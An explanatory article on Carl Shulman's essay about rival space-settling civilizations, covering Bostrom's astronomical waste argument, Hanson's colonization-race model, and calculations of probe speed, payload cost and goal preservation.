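# Carl Shulman's "Spreading happiness to the stars" and the dispute over which values would settle the universe

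## What a civilization could reach, and why its use matters

"Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading" is a short essay by the researcher Carl Shulman about competition between civilizations that settle space. Shulman imagines two advanced civilizations, close neighbours in an otherwise empty universe, that begin expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can, and produce much less happiness, or outright misery. If the Locusts are bound to take almost everything, there is little anyone can do to make the far future good. If the two sides split the universe evenly and waste nothing, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all. Shulman was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that a race for the stars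 favors colonists who burn up resources for speed.

The essay appeared on 17 September 2012 on Reflective Disequilibrium, a blog that Shulman started that March. According to the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, it is 929 words long. Shulman is a Canadian-American born around 1982. He has a philosophy degree from Harvard and has worked at a hedge fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Around 2021, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, listed him as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and an adviser to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

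### Astronomical waste

The question's importance rests on an argument in *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Stars are giving off energy that nobody uses and nobody can ever recover. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people, so Bostrom argues that each year of delay in settling space means fewer people get to live.

To estimate the number, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has 10¹³ stars. He also assumes that the energy of one star could power computers performing 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. That makes 10²⁵ simulated minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means losing 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Readers who doubt that a simulation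 can be a person can use his estimate for biological humans, which assumes ten billion people around each star. That makes 10²³ people in the supercluster and a loss of more than 10¹³ lives per second. The first estimate is a thousand trillion times larger, but the same argument follows from either.

Bostrom argues for caution over hurry, because humanity could lose more by never settling the universe than by settling it late. He calls a risk existential if it threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. People today might speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. If we assume, for simplicity, that the resources stay useful for a billion years, then one percentage point of existential risk means losing one percent of everything in expectation, as much as a delay of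 ten million years. Bostrom says that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* names Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as a source of the view that anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future should work on existential risk alone. Bostrom used the title phrase to mean the loss from delayed expansion, but many writers, including Shulman, use it to mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, as the EA Forum's *astronomical waste* entry notes.

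Bostrom also assumes that these lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that present human lives usually are, and since a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. The Locusts could provide them too, but wouldn't care to. If settlers like them win the competition for the stars, humanity could avoid extinction, spread as widely as physics allows and still produce almost none of the value in Bostrom's sum. Shulman's essay examines whether survivors who do want to use the resources well could keep enough of them.

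### How far probes could go

Most writers on the subject expect settlement to begin with von Neumann probes, robotic spacecraft that copy themselves. A probe would land on an asteroid or planet, use sunlight and mined rock to build more probes, and launch them at further targets. The home civilization would need to build and launch only the first wave.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), both at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked out in *Eternity in six hours* what that first wave would require if the targets were other galaxies. They assumed only technology that known physics permits and that nature or existing engineering already suggests. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn half of it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Because each new collector powers more mining, this takes about 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four. The collectors would then power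 electromagnetic guns to launch the probes, which would need to carry fuel only for braking. In their model, the replicator that arrives and copies itself weighs 30 grams. They defend this guess by comparing it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Storing the replicator's control software and blueprints would take no more than a few grams.

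| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Farthest reach | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 1.24 billion parsecs | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 2.33 billion parsecs | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | antimatter | 5 kg | 4.09 billion parsecs | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

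The last column assumes that the collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into usable power, that the guns lose half of that power, and that two probes leave for each galaxy, or forty at the highest speed, because a speck of dust can destroy a probe at that speed. The six hours in the title are the worst case. A 500-tonne replicator would require as much as 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still short compared with a star's lifetime.

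These probes fly straight to their target galaxies and spread out from there, so two or three generations of copies are enough to reach every star. Settlement by short hops, as in Hanson's model, takes many generations and gives selection far more opportunity to act. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that travel beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours would become problematic if large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, and that any loss of rocket efficiency steeply raises the fuel load.

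No probe could reach every galaxy that astronomers can see, however much energy it used. The expansion of space is accelerating, so a galaxy that is far enough away will always recede faster than a signal or ship can close the gap. Cosmologists call the boundary beyond which galaxies are unreachable the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), it exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates. Most galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deep-field images have already crossed it. Astronomers can still see their old light, but nothing that leaves Earth now will ever reach them.

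Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit for travel at light speed at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. Slower craft reach much less than their speed suggests, because the expansion of the universe also slows anything that coasts. At half the speed of light, a probe covers about a quarter of that distance, and since volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only about 2% of the reachable universe. Stopping every billion years to accelerate again would nearly double its range. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) calls this loss of speed a crucial drag on expansion below light speed, one that Frank Tipler never calculated in his well-known early work on self-replicating probes. A civilization that wants most of what exists within the horizon therefore has a strong reason to travel fast, whatever it plans to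 do on arrival.

Sandberg uses rough figures of 10¹⁰ stars in the galaxy, 10¹⁵ in a supercluster and 10²² in the reachable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg had earlier given the Milky Way 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, and Bostrom's count for the Virgo Supercluster is a hundredth of Sandberg's figure for a supercluster. These differences hardly matter, because Sandberg's figure for the reachable universe is ten million times his figure for a supercluster. Nearly everything a civilization could ever use lies outside its own supercluster. Bostrom's estimates of the loss are enormous even though they leave all of this out. He excluded it partly because someone else is more likely to have reached more distant regions first.

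### Why anyone would go

Reaching the stars is physically possible, but people would still have to become able to do it and want to. Shulman considered whether they could become able in a companion post, "Can catch-up growth take us to the stars?", published the same day as the essay on happiness. He imagined technology frozen at roughly its 2012 level and asked how far the world could scale up what it already had. If everyone earned what Swedes earn and spent the same 3.62% of it on research, world research spending would rise from $1.276 trillion a year to $9.9 trillion, almost eightfold. Farming at the best existing yields, for a mostly vegetarian population, might feed eight times as many people. Better upbringing and reproductive technology could double the average income. Together, these changes could increase research effort more than a hundredfold, and Earth has around a billion years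 left before changes in the Sun ruin it.

Shulman granted that rich countries' populations are shrinking, that poor countries have caught up only intermittently, and that a freeze on invention is unrealistic, and he did not offer this as a forecast. The exercise instead puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that settling the galaxy is possible but will not happen in a million years. Few specialists seem to say this. A review for the Global Priorities Project found no book or scientific paper arguing that interstellar settlement is impossible in principle. Of the four people interviewed for it, only the novelist Charles Stross was pessimistic, and even he expected settlement to happen if advanced AI and robotics arrive.

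He argued that the payoff would be so uncertain and so far off that nobody would finance the voyage for profit. The review mentioned a forthcoming reply from Shulman, who in October 2018 published a post on what colonization could earn for people who never leave home.

A 5 kg probe at 99% of light speed carries 2.74 × 10¹⁸ joules, by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. Sunlight brings about two million times as much energy to Earth's surface in a year, 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules. If the launcher wastes half its power, the ratio falls to about a million, which agrees with the six orders of magnitude in Shulman's post. Suppose machines at the destination collect that much energy every year, and the first year's worth of benefits gets home a century after launch. Shulman's table reduces the value by 7% for each year of waiting, which leaves a factor of about 0.0007 after 100 years. A million times 0.0007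 is 700, so the present value of one year's collected energy is 700 times the energy used for the mission. Even if forty probes had to fly for one to arrive, it would be more than 17 times the energy used.

A long wait could make the launch unprofitable. At 7% interest, a single harvest of that size no longer covers the launch cost after about 190 years, which is why Shulman says that a mission at 1% of light speed would need low interest rates or very quick construction. A larger harvest would justify a longer wait. Collectors all around a Sun-like star would take in some two billion times more energy, and at the same interest rate, one year of that energy would still be worth about a hundred million times the launch cost after 230 years.

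The calculation assumes that a joule at another star is worth as much as a joule at home, and it leaves out the resources needed to design the probe. Shulman defends the first assumption mostly by arguing that the colony could send back information. It could run experiments, develop designs and make entertainment, then beam the results home, saving the home system the energy it would have spent on the same work. Ships could also bring matter home, wastefully at high speed or more efficiently at low speed. With a margin of 700, most of the value could be lost before the investment failed.

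Keeping ownership of the colony is a harder condition to meet. Investors profit only if machines many light-years away keep serving them for centuries, which Shulman suggests might require extraordinarily stable artificial intelligence. If the colony owes its founders nothing and becomes one more trading partner, its benefits go to everyone at home, so each potential investor would rather someone else paid. A large government might still think it worthwhile. Investors also have to account for war and confiscation. For example, an investor who expects to lose 2% a year to a wealth tax has to discount future returns by at least 2% a year.

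Profit is only one of many motives for expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg also list spreading value, exploring, escaping a dominant power, stopping others from escaping, insuring against disaster, and fear that a rival will get there first. For nobody to go, every group capable of going would have to want to stay, or someone would have to stop the others. This seems a strong reason to expect expansion, but it also means that the settlers may have different motives and only some of them may care about happiness.

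### If merely possible people count for less

Bostrom's total includes lives that might otherwise never begin, and many people reject adding them up this way. On some views, each extra life adds less value as the population grows, so a vast future does not automatically outweigh everything else. Shulman responded in 2014 by pointing to populations that nobody can now affect. Past humans, and especially past animals, greatly outnumber the present generation, and there may be life elsewhere. Compared with all of these, even a very large future population is a modest addition, so the value of each further life hardly falls and numbers matter nearly as much as they do in Bostrom's total.

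A person-affecting view goes further and holds that outcomes matter only for particular people. The version that Shulman discussed in November 2019 counts only those who will exist whatever we choose. Hardly any future people on Earth qualify, because almost any action soon changes which sperm meets which egg, and so who is born. The philosopher Michael Plant had used such a view to argue for concentrating on people and long-lived animals alive today.

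Bostrom had anticipated part of this in 2003. If nobody now alive will see the settlement of space, then on a person-affecting view sudden extinction takes about 40 years from each of some six billion people. That is a catastrophe of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease, and it no longer outweighs every other concern. He added that it would be rash to put the chance of radical life extension in our time below 1%, and that even a 1% chance of an astronomically large benefit to living people could dominate the calculation.

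Shulman accepts the principle for the sake of argument but disputes how many people it covers. One reason is life extension. Another is that distant aliens may exist whatever happens here, since nothing we do can affect them sooner than light could reach them. If some of them live long enough, a civilization descended from ours could one day help them, so founding it would matter for their sake. He also considers copying minds. If a living person's mind divided into several successors, and all of them counted as that same person, then people who already exist could multiply without limit and fill the reachable universe. Philosophers who think such a division is death would not accept this last argument.

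These arguments do not fully restore Bostrom's original sum. The argument from copying depends on an unsettled question about personal identity. In the argument about aliens, our descendants matter only as a means of helping others, and the stakes are smaller overall. Still, someone who gives each possibility even a modest chance can no longer dismiss the far future on person-affecting grounds.

The practical advice may still change if the benefit has to reach people alive now, because many of them would die during a delay. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then no longer justify waiting ten million years. Bostrom returned to this question much later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares developing artificial intelligence far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that, for existing people, even a high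 probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The working paper leaves the impersonal case for minimizing existential risk to future work.

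## Robin Hanson's case that a race uses up the resources

Several astronomers before Hanson had expected competition among the stars to favor restraint. Michael Papagiannis of Harvard thought that only civilizations able to give up material growth would survive, so the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson reached nearly the opposite conclusion by treating settlement as a race for unowned land. If anyone may take an unclaimed star, the stars go to whoever arrives first, and after enough rounds the first to arrive will be those who gave up everything else for speed. He credits a comment by Carl Feynman for the idea of this selection effect. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a book chapter about life a million years from now, Hanson retold the argument for general readers, with one important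 change.

### What the race requires

Hanson calls a concentration of usable resources, such as a star, an "oasis", and whatever colonists send to settle one a "seed". A seed might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship.

Hanson's argument begins with the absence of property rights, because he thinks nobody could enforce a claim to an oasis that nobody has reached, least of all against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of light speed. For selection to have an effect, colonists must differ in what they want, their descendants must mostly want the same things they did, and there must be many generations of colonies. Technology must also have more or less stopped improving and be available to nearly everyone, so that latecomers can't overtake the leaders with better ships.

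Hanson's remaining assumption is that no government can stop the race. He grants that one could at first, while the home economy is still growing fast, because the center could send richer and better-equipped forces after any rebels. That advantage disappears once growth slows. Orders and weapons travel no faster than light, and a distant target has more time to dodge. A government could still prevent the race by keeping all colonists' goals nearly identical for a million years, but it would have to start when competitive colonization first becomes possible.

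Hanson gets many generations by also assuming that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage. Seeds fail more often the farther they fly, so the fastest way to travel very far is to stop often and build new ones. Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic probes would violate this assumption.

### How the leading edge moves

The central quantity in the 1998 model is generational growth, G, the number of surviving seeds that each colony produces:

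G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources a colony has left at launch after building its launching equipment. C is the amount each seed requires, so the colony launches R/C seeds. A is the number of seeds it must launch for one, on average, to survive the trip. Waiting longer raises R, flying farther raises A, and building faster or tougher seeds raises C.

Each generation covers a distance x in a time T, which includes the wait at the oasis and the flight. The leading edge moves at the highest average speed, x/T, for which G, the average number of seeds per oasis that survive, is at least 1. If G is below 1, the lineage shrinks each generation and dies out. If G is above 1, the colonists have seeds to spare, so some could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther without dying out. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until the colonists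 there have no seeds to spare and G equals 1.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light, that half of them are lost every 5 light-years, and that a colony has the resources to launch 64 seeds after 30 years.

| Distance per hop | Seeds needed for one survivor | G | Years per generation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 light-years | 16 | 4 | 70 | 29% of light speed |
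| 30 light-years | 64 | 1 | 90 | 33% of light speed |
| 35 light-years | 128 | 0.5 | 100 | 35% of light speed |

Colonists who hop 30 light-years at a time take the leading edge, even though they lose 63 of every 64 seeds. Those who hop 20 light-years multiply fourfold in each generation but fall behind, and those who hop 35 are the fastest until they die out.

Suppose some of these colonists spend half their resources on making life pleasant. With 32 seeds, they advance only 25 light-years every 80 years, or just over 31% of light speed. The difference in speed is small, but after a million years they are about 21,000 light-years behind, and others have had first choice of every oasis in between.

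Better seeds can also absorb a lot of resources. If the danger per light-year is constant, making a seed twice as hard to destroy reduces A to its square root. In the example, a 30-light-year hop would then need 8 seeds instead of 64, so colonists would spend up to eight times as many resources on each one. By the same rule, Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth a million seeds that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

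Even colonists in a race would wait before leaving. If the colony in the example had the resources for 8 seeds after 20 years and 256 after 60, launching at either time would give a lower average speed than launching after 30. Hanson shows that, if the danger in flight is constant, leading-edge colonists always wait until growth at their oasis has begun to slow. He infers that colonists with the goals that selection favors would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth slowed here.

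### Behind the leading edge

Many colonists who use the fastest strategy still fall behind, because small delays add up. By the time they arrive, others have taken the best oases. They settle for poorer ones, stay longer to build up resources, and send out more seeds at lower speeds, which puts them further behind. If the race has been intense, as Hanson thinks more likely, selection also favors colonists who keep trying to return to the front. Such colonists would give up a middling speed for a chance at a much higher one, even at the risk of a much lower one.

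If everyone behaved this way, a traveller far behind the front would find the wreckage of failed seeds, abandoned colonies and none of the best resources. Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling, meaning whatever supports rapid growth, and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The race may leave starlight and the mass of stars mostly unused, because the huge structures needed to collect them might take too long to return the resources used to build them.

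Hanson used this to explain how colonists could have passed through our region and left it looking empty. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. This is weak evidence for his model, since the sky would look the same if nobody had ever come. He acknowledges that nothing astronomers see is puzzling if expanding civilizations are extremely rare. But if colonists in the race do leave starlight unused, they forgo the resource on which Bostrom based his estimate of the possible future population. Hanson does not estimate in either work what fraction of a galaxy's resources the race would consume.

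In 1998 Hanson expected very few colonists to remain far behind the front. But he admitted that slower waves with different preferences might follow the first, and he called his neglect of them perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis. A second wave leaving from the same place at 79% of the first wave's speed would still reach about half as much volume.

By 2008 Hanson expected the interior to be full of life. In a passage headed "Staying Behind", he points out that a lineage can remain competitive for a long time even if, at oases far behind the front, it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who stay put. At the front, in the invented example, holding back one seed in 64 would leave a lineage about 400 light-years behind after a million years. Far behind the front, a lineage loses much less by doing this, because colonies there have little chance of catching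 up anyway. Selection therefore works only weakly against staying put, and Hanson thinks some colonists probably would stay.

Only a few settlers would have to stay behind for a region to be developed. If some stayed at every settled oasis, all of these oases would soon be well developed. Even if they stayed at only a few, those oases could send seeds to their empty neighbours, and the region would take only a little longer to fill. Hanson also assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes far more resources than it yields, which others dispute. If he is right, the first settlers could hold their oases indefinitely. Who owned the interior would then depend on which lineages had been at the leading edge and how often they had left settlers behind.

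This concedes much of Shulman's point four years before he made it. Selection determines how colonists behave at the frontier, but most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind it. A lineage could race as hard as any other and still leave behind settlers who fill their star systems with happy lives, which is roughly where Shulman's reply begins.

The passage only partly supports Shulman's argument, though. Hanson describes the choices of those who stay as somewhat arbitrary, so selection neither rules out happy lives nor favors them. At the pace in the example, a million years of racing takes about 11,000 generations, and a lineage would have to preserve its concern for happiness through all of them. Its settlers would also get only the resources the racers had left behind.

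Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his model's assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. These minimums imply an expected share of only 0.25%. He would still consider that very good forecasting so far ahead, and he thinks the model is a useful baseline even if its assumptions turn out to be badly wrong.

Hanson also declines to praise or condemn this future. Life at the front would be as hard as it is for most wild animals, or as it was for most people living at subsistence level, but he thinks colonists could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in it. He says that whether he would welcome such a world depends on the realistic alternatives. He did not predict the outright misery that Shulman imagines the Locusts might produce.

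### Spending more to arrive first

Hanson's equations don't specify how many resources a given speed requires. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whom Hanson had thanked for comments on the 1998 paper, later discussed this question under a short online post, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. The post argued against the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use to gain resources. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a civilization could send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more would gain it nothing.

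Dai answered with a language model's passage, which he said matched his own understanding. To beat a rival to a star, a ship must go faster, and the energy needed rises without limit as the ship approaches the speed of light. Carrying fuel for braking multiplies the mass at launch. Either side can therefore always use more resources to arrive first, and according to the passage, an uncoordinated race would turn almost all available mass and energy into propulsion.

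The physics is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Over 100 light-years, raising a ship's speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times the energy and saves eleven months. Going to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves one month. A month is enough to win if the first to arrive keeps the whole system, but the faster ship arrives later if gathering the extra energy delays its launch by more than a month. Another commenter raised a similar objection, and Dai agreed that the passage was inconclusive.

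He then suggested that rivals could burn resources by sending more ships instead of faster ones. In his simple model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second of equal value. Each receives a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort. If player A spends cA and player B spends cB, A ends up with:

0.5 − cA + cA / (cA + cB)

Once each player is spending 0.25, half of what it owns, neither can do better by spending more or less. They split the second galaxy evenly, as they would have if neither had spent anything, but they have used up a quarter of the two galaxies' combined value. If the second galaxy were worth twice as much as the first, each player would spend everything it had, and the loss would rise to a third. These figures assume that extra effort always wins a larger share. If a few probes are enough to secure a star system, the waste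 could be far smaller.

Dai's argument is stronger if civilizations can't compete directly for very distant galaxies and can convert a star's mass to energy quickly, perhaps with small black holes. Colonies would then keep finding new targets within range and have plenty of energy to spend competing for them. This would also bring back the many generations that Hanson's model needs.

The rivals might instead agree not to race. Greenblatt thinks this would be fairly easy, partly because he doubts that strongly locust-like values are likely. Dai replies that even easy negotiations can favor whoever is more willing to risk ruin. His original post illustrates this with a game. Player A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2 and ruin for both at 0. Player B values winning at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first, then B, and each may surrender, pass, or press a button that gives the presser a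 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B would press, since pressing is worth 1.8 to B and passing only 1.5. A can foresee this. For A, pressing first is worth 1.8, letting B press is worth 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders at once, and B wins without taking the risk.

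## Carl Shulman's case that happiness costs colonizers almost nothing

Hanson's colonists fall behind whenever they spend resources on anything except the race. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman accepts this, so his Eudaimonians travel at close to top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then turn resources into happy lives. The only thing they carry during the race that the Locusts don't is an instruction about what to do afterwards.

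### The weight of an instruction

A von Neumann probe needs an artificial intelligence to run it, along with star charts and a large library of engineering knowledge. Shulman guesses that this might fill many exabytes. The payload, meaning the instructions for using resources once expansion is over, might add one gigabyte per exabyte, or one part in a billion. It could specify what to create or simply require the probe to obey orders that arrive after the frontier has passed.

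Engines, shielding and factory equipment could outweigh the data by orders of magnitude, so Shulman suggests that carrying the data might slow travel by only a trillionth. At that rate, by the time the Locusts had covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, or less than four days' flight.

Shulman gives the trillionth as an example without deriving it, but Armstrong and Sandberg's figures lead to a similar number. Suppose three grams of their 30-gram replicator are data. A payload of a billionth of those three grams adds one part in ten billion to the probe's mass. With the same launch energy, a probe at 99% of light speed would lose just under two trillionths of its speed.

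### Arriving four days late

In an endless universe, even this penalty would eventually let the faster probes get around the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. But if the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, the Locusts must travel 10¹³ light-years to gain 10 light-years. That journey is more than 600 times the distance to the edge of the reachable universe.

This doesn't yet show that the Eudaimonians get a fair share. If the first to arrive keeps an oasis, a side that arrives four days late loses it just as surely as one that arrives a million years late. The Eudaimonians' starting position partly protects them. At 15 billion light-years, they are 0.015 light-years behind, so they still win every galaxy that is more than 0.015 light-years closer to their home than to the Locusts' home. With homes 10 light-years apart, they win about 49.9% of the galaxies at that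 distance. A head start matters far more. If both sides travel at nearly light speed, a side that launches five years early would win about three quarters of those galaxies.

Rivals who leave from the same place have no such protection, and the outcome between them depends on luck. Shulman expects meteorite impacts, supernova radiation and differences in the distance between stars to matter much more than the payload. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Locusts arrive 3.65 days earlier on average, and that each side's arrival times vary independently in a bell curve around its average.

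| Standard deviation of each side's arrival time | Galaxies the Locusts reach first |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.5% |
| 30 days | 53.4% |
| 1 year | 50.3% |
| 10 years | 50.03% |

One year is a very small variation in a voyage of 10 billion years. A trillionth of light speed is 0.3 millimetres per second, and a launcher would have to be more precise than that for the payload to determine which side arrives first. But variation helps the Eudaimonians only if it affects the two sides differently, and probes on the same route face many of the same hazards. If each side sends many probes to a galaxy, only the first probe to arrive matters for that side, and its arrival time varies less than that of a probe sent alone.

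### Racing first

A commenter named Siddharth objected that the Locusts would outnumber the Eudaimonians, because they would use every new system to build more probes while the Eudaimonians used theirs to create happiness. Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians would also build probes first, and would switch to creating happiness as doing so hindered their expansion less.

The Eudaimonians would therefore burn some of the cosmic commons too. If an abandoned launch site can noticeably help the probes ahead of it, they should use it that way, because they gain more resources than they lose. The Locusts would go much further. Shulman imagines them taking whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier. Such efforts would yield less and less as unclaimed oases run out. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last oases they settled,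 and could cut back well before then.

Volume grows with the cube of distance, so waste early in the expansion uses up a relatively small share of the total resources. Even if the Eudaimonians used up everything within half the distance they eventually reached, they would lose only an eighth of the total.

Hanson largely agreed in the comments. He wrote that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else. But he thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control", and he pointed Shulman to a passage he had written on colonists who stay behind. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

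The Locusts still have one advantage, because they will burn a star to gain a thousandth of another and the Eudaimonians won't. How much extra territory this gains them depends on how much faster they can travel by burning a star.

### How much speed a star can buy

Sandberg worked this out for a civilization that can convert matter entirely into energy. Suppose it has resources of mass R, makes a share f of them into probes, and uses the rest to power the launch. The available energy is (1 − f)Rc². Accelerating the probes, which together weigh fR, takes (γ − 1)fRc². Here γ is the Lorentz factor, which is 1 for a craft at rest and rises without limit as the craft approaches light speed. Setting the two energies equal gives γ = 1/f. Since v = c√(1 − 1/γ²), the speed is:

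v = c√(1 − f²)

A civilization that turns half its resources into probes can launch them at 87% of light speed. If it turns only a tenth into probes, it can launch them at 99.5%, and if only a hundredth, at 99.995%. Going from a tenth to a hundredth means launching 90% fewer probes, each about half a percent faster.

Half a percent is still worth having, since it saves about five million years over a billion light-years. But the civilization doesn't have to launch fewer probes to gain it. It can settle nearby stars first and use their matter as fuel. The fuel required is proportional to γ − 1, and the matter within a given radius grows with the cube of the radius, so the radius it must harvest grows only with the cube root of γ − 1. Even in Sandberg's extreme case of γ = 10⁸, at which the faint background radiation of space would strike a probe hard enough to create new particles, the harvest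 radius is just 464 times the radius needed for γ = 2.

If a launch at γ = 2 took one entire solar system, a launch at γ = 10⁸ would take a hundred million, or one in 10¹⁴ of the systems Sandberg counts in the reachable universe. If the probes also had to carry fuel to brake, the launch would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ systems even with ideal rockets, still less than a millionth of the total.

Probes made of ordinary matter would have a much lower speed limit, because thin interstellar gas heats them as they fly. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12, and a thin rod at γ = 96. Once both sides reach such a limit, the Locusts can't go faster by burning another star. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion takes a very small part of the resources a civilization can reach.

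*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a race that might be much more wasteful. Its author imagines probes that collect matter and copy themselves on the way, instead of coasting to a distant galaxy. Such a probe has to throw some of that matter backward to bring the rest up to its own speed. At 99% of light speed, even an ideal rocket could keep only about one kilogram in fourteen. The author expects the first probes to ruin much of what they pass, leaving little for patient Eudaimonians to use afterwards. A commenter replied that detours to collect matter would lose more time than going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed would save. The author answered that stops could be rare enough to keep the average speed above 90% of light speed. Neither of them calculated whether the benefits of collecting matter would outweigh the losses, so the post identifies only a possible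 exception to Sandberg's result.

### Lottery tickets and unequal rivals

Rivals at the speed limit can still compete by sending more probes. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets, since each has some chance of arriving first, and he accepts that sending more could use up any amount of resources. Dai similarly suggests that rivals might waste resources on extra ships. This complicates Shulman's argument, because the random variation that makes the payload unimportant also makes extra probes worth sending.

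The amount of waste depends on how much the probes' arrival times vary. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a colony would take about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use, so a probe built along the way would arrive decades behind those that flew straight past. If arrival times vary by only a year or so, the payload hardly matters and these later probes have almost no chance of arriving first, so each side would put only its starting resources into the race. If arrival times vary by centuries, resources from every system captured on the way could also go into the race, and the waste could be severe.

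A civilization that starts out poorer has worse prospects in Sandberg's analysis than in Shulman's. When two groups leave from the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing, the richer one can win everything by sending the same probes to the same targets and using its extra resources to make them faster. For example, at γ = 10, a probe with 10% more launch energy crosses a billion light-years about 800,000 years sooner. Shulman's payload delays a probe by about nine hours over the same distance.

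The poorer group can concentrate on a few targets, launch in secret, or gather resources before its main attempt. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources travels 200 light-years in 240 years. Its rival would take 361 years if it left directly, but it can arrive in 214 by harvesting nearby systems first. It has to harvest for between 7 and 40 years. The richer group could do the same, so the plan depends on surprise.

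Shulman's even split therefore requires a light payload and two sides that are about equally rich, both able to reach the speed limit, or far enough apart at the start to have their own territory. In either analysis, a side's goals have little effect on whether it wins. Eudaimonians who began with more resources could shut out the Locusts just as completely.

### Whether to wait before using resources

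Sandberg also warns that using resources too early could reduce what they yield by a factor of 10³⁰. When a computer erases a bit of information, it must release a minimum amount of energy as heat, proportional to the temperature of its surroundings. Space cools as the universe expands, so the same energy might support vastly more computation in the distant future. If so, anything that made the Eudaimonians use their stars promptly would destroy almost all the value they hoped to create.

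Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject this calculation. The calculation assumes that computers can dispose of their disorder only into the background radiation. They could also pass it to any matter that has not yet reached equilibrium, such as two bodies at different temperatures, and the universe today is full of such matter. Doing so is no less efficient now than it would be later. Until a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted these opportunities, Bennett and colleagues find no reason for it to wait.

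If they are right, the Eudaimonians can begin creating happy lives as soon as an oasis is no longer useful in the race. In the comments on his essay, Shulman had conceded that the need for defence might disrupt plans to extract energy slowly over trillions of years, but noted that settlers could still use the energy quickly for computation.

### Keeping the payload intact

The Eudaimonians' plan also fails if their probes lose the goal of spreading happiness on the way. In living things, copying errors create the variation that selection acts on. Shulman expects such changes to be many orders of magnitude rarer in computers, which can compare redundant copies and correct mistakes.

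In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could let institutions pursue almost any goal for millions and plausibly trillions of years. When a reader in the report's EA Forum discussion asked how much storage this would take, Finnveden did the calculation for a petabyte (a million gigabytes) kept for a billion years. He used an error rate for ordinary computer memory, at which a single unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving that long. If a computer stores each bit three times and resets all three copies to the majority value every day, about a million errors remain. With five copies of each bit, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, in case an accident destroys one site, brings the total to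 25.

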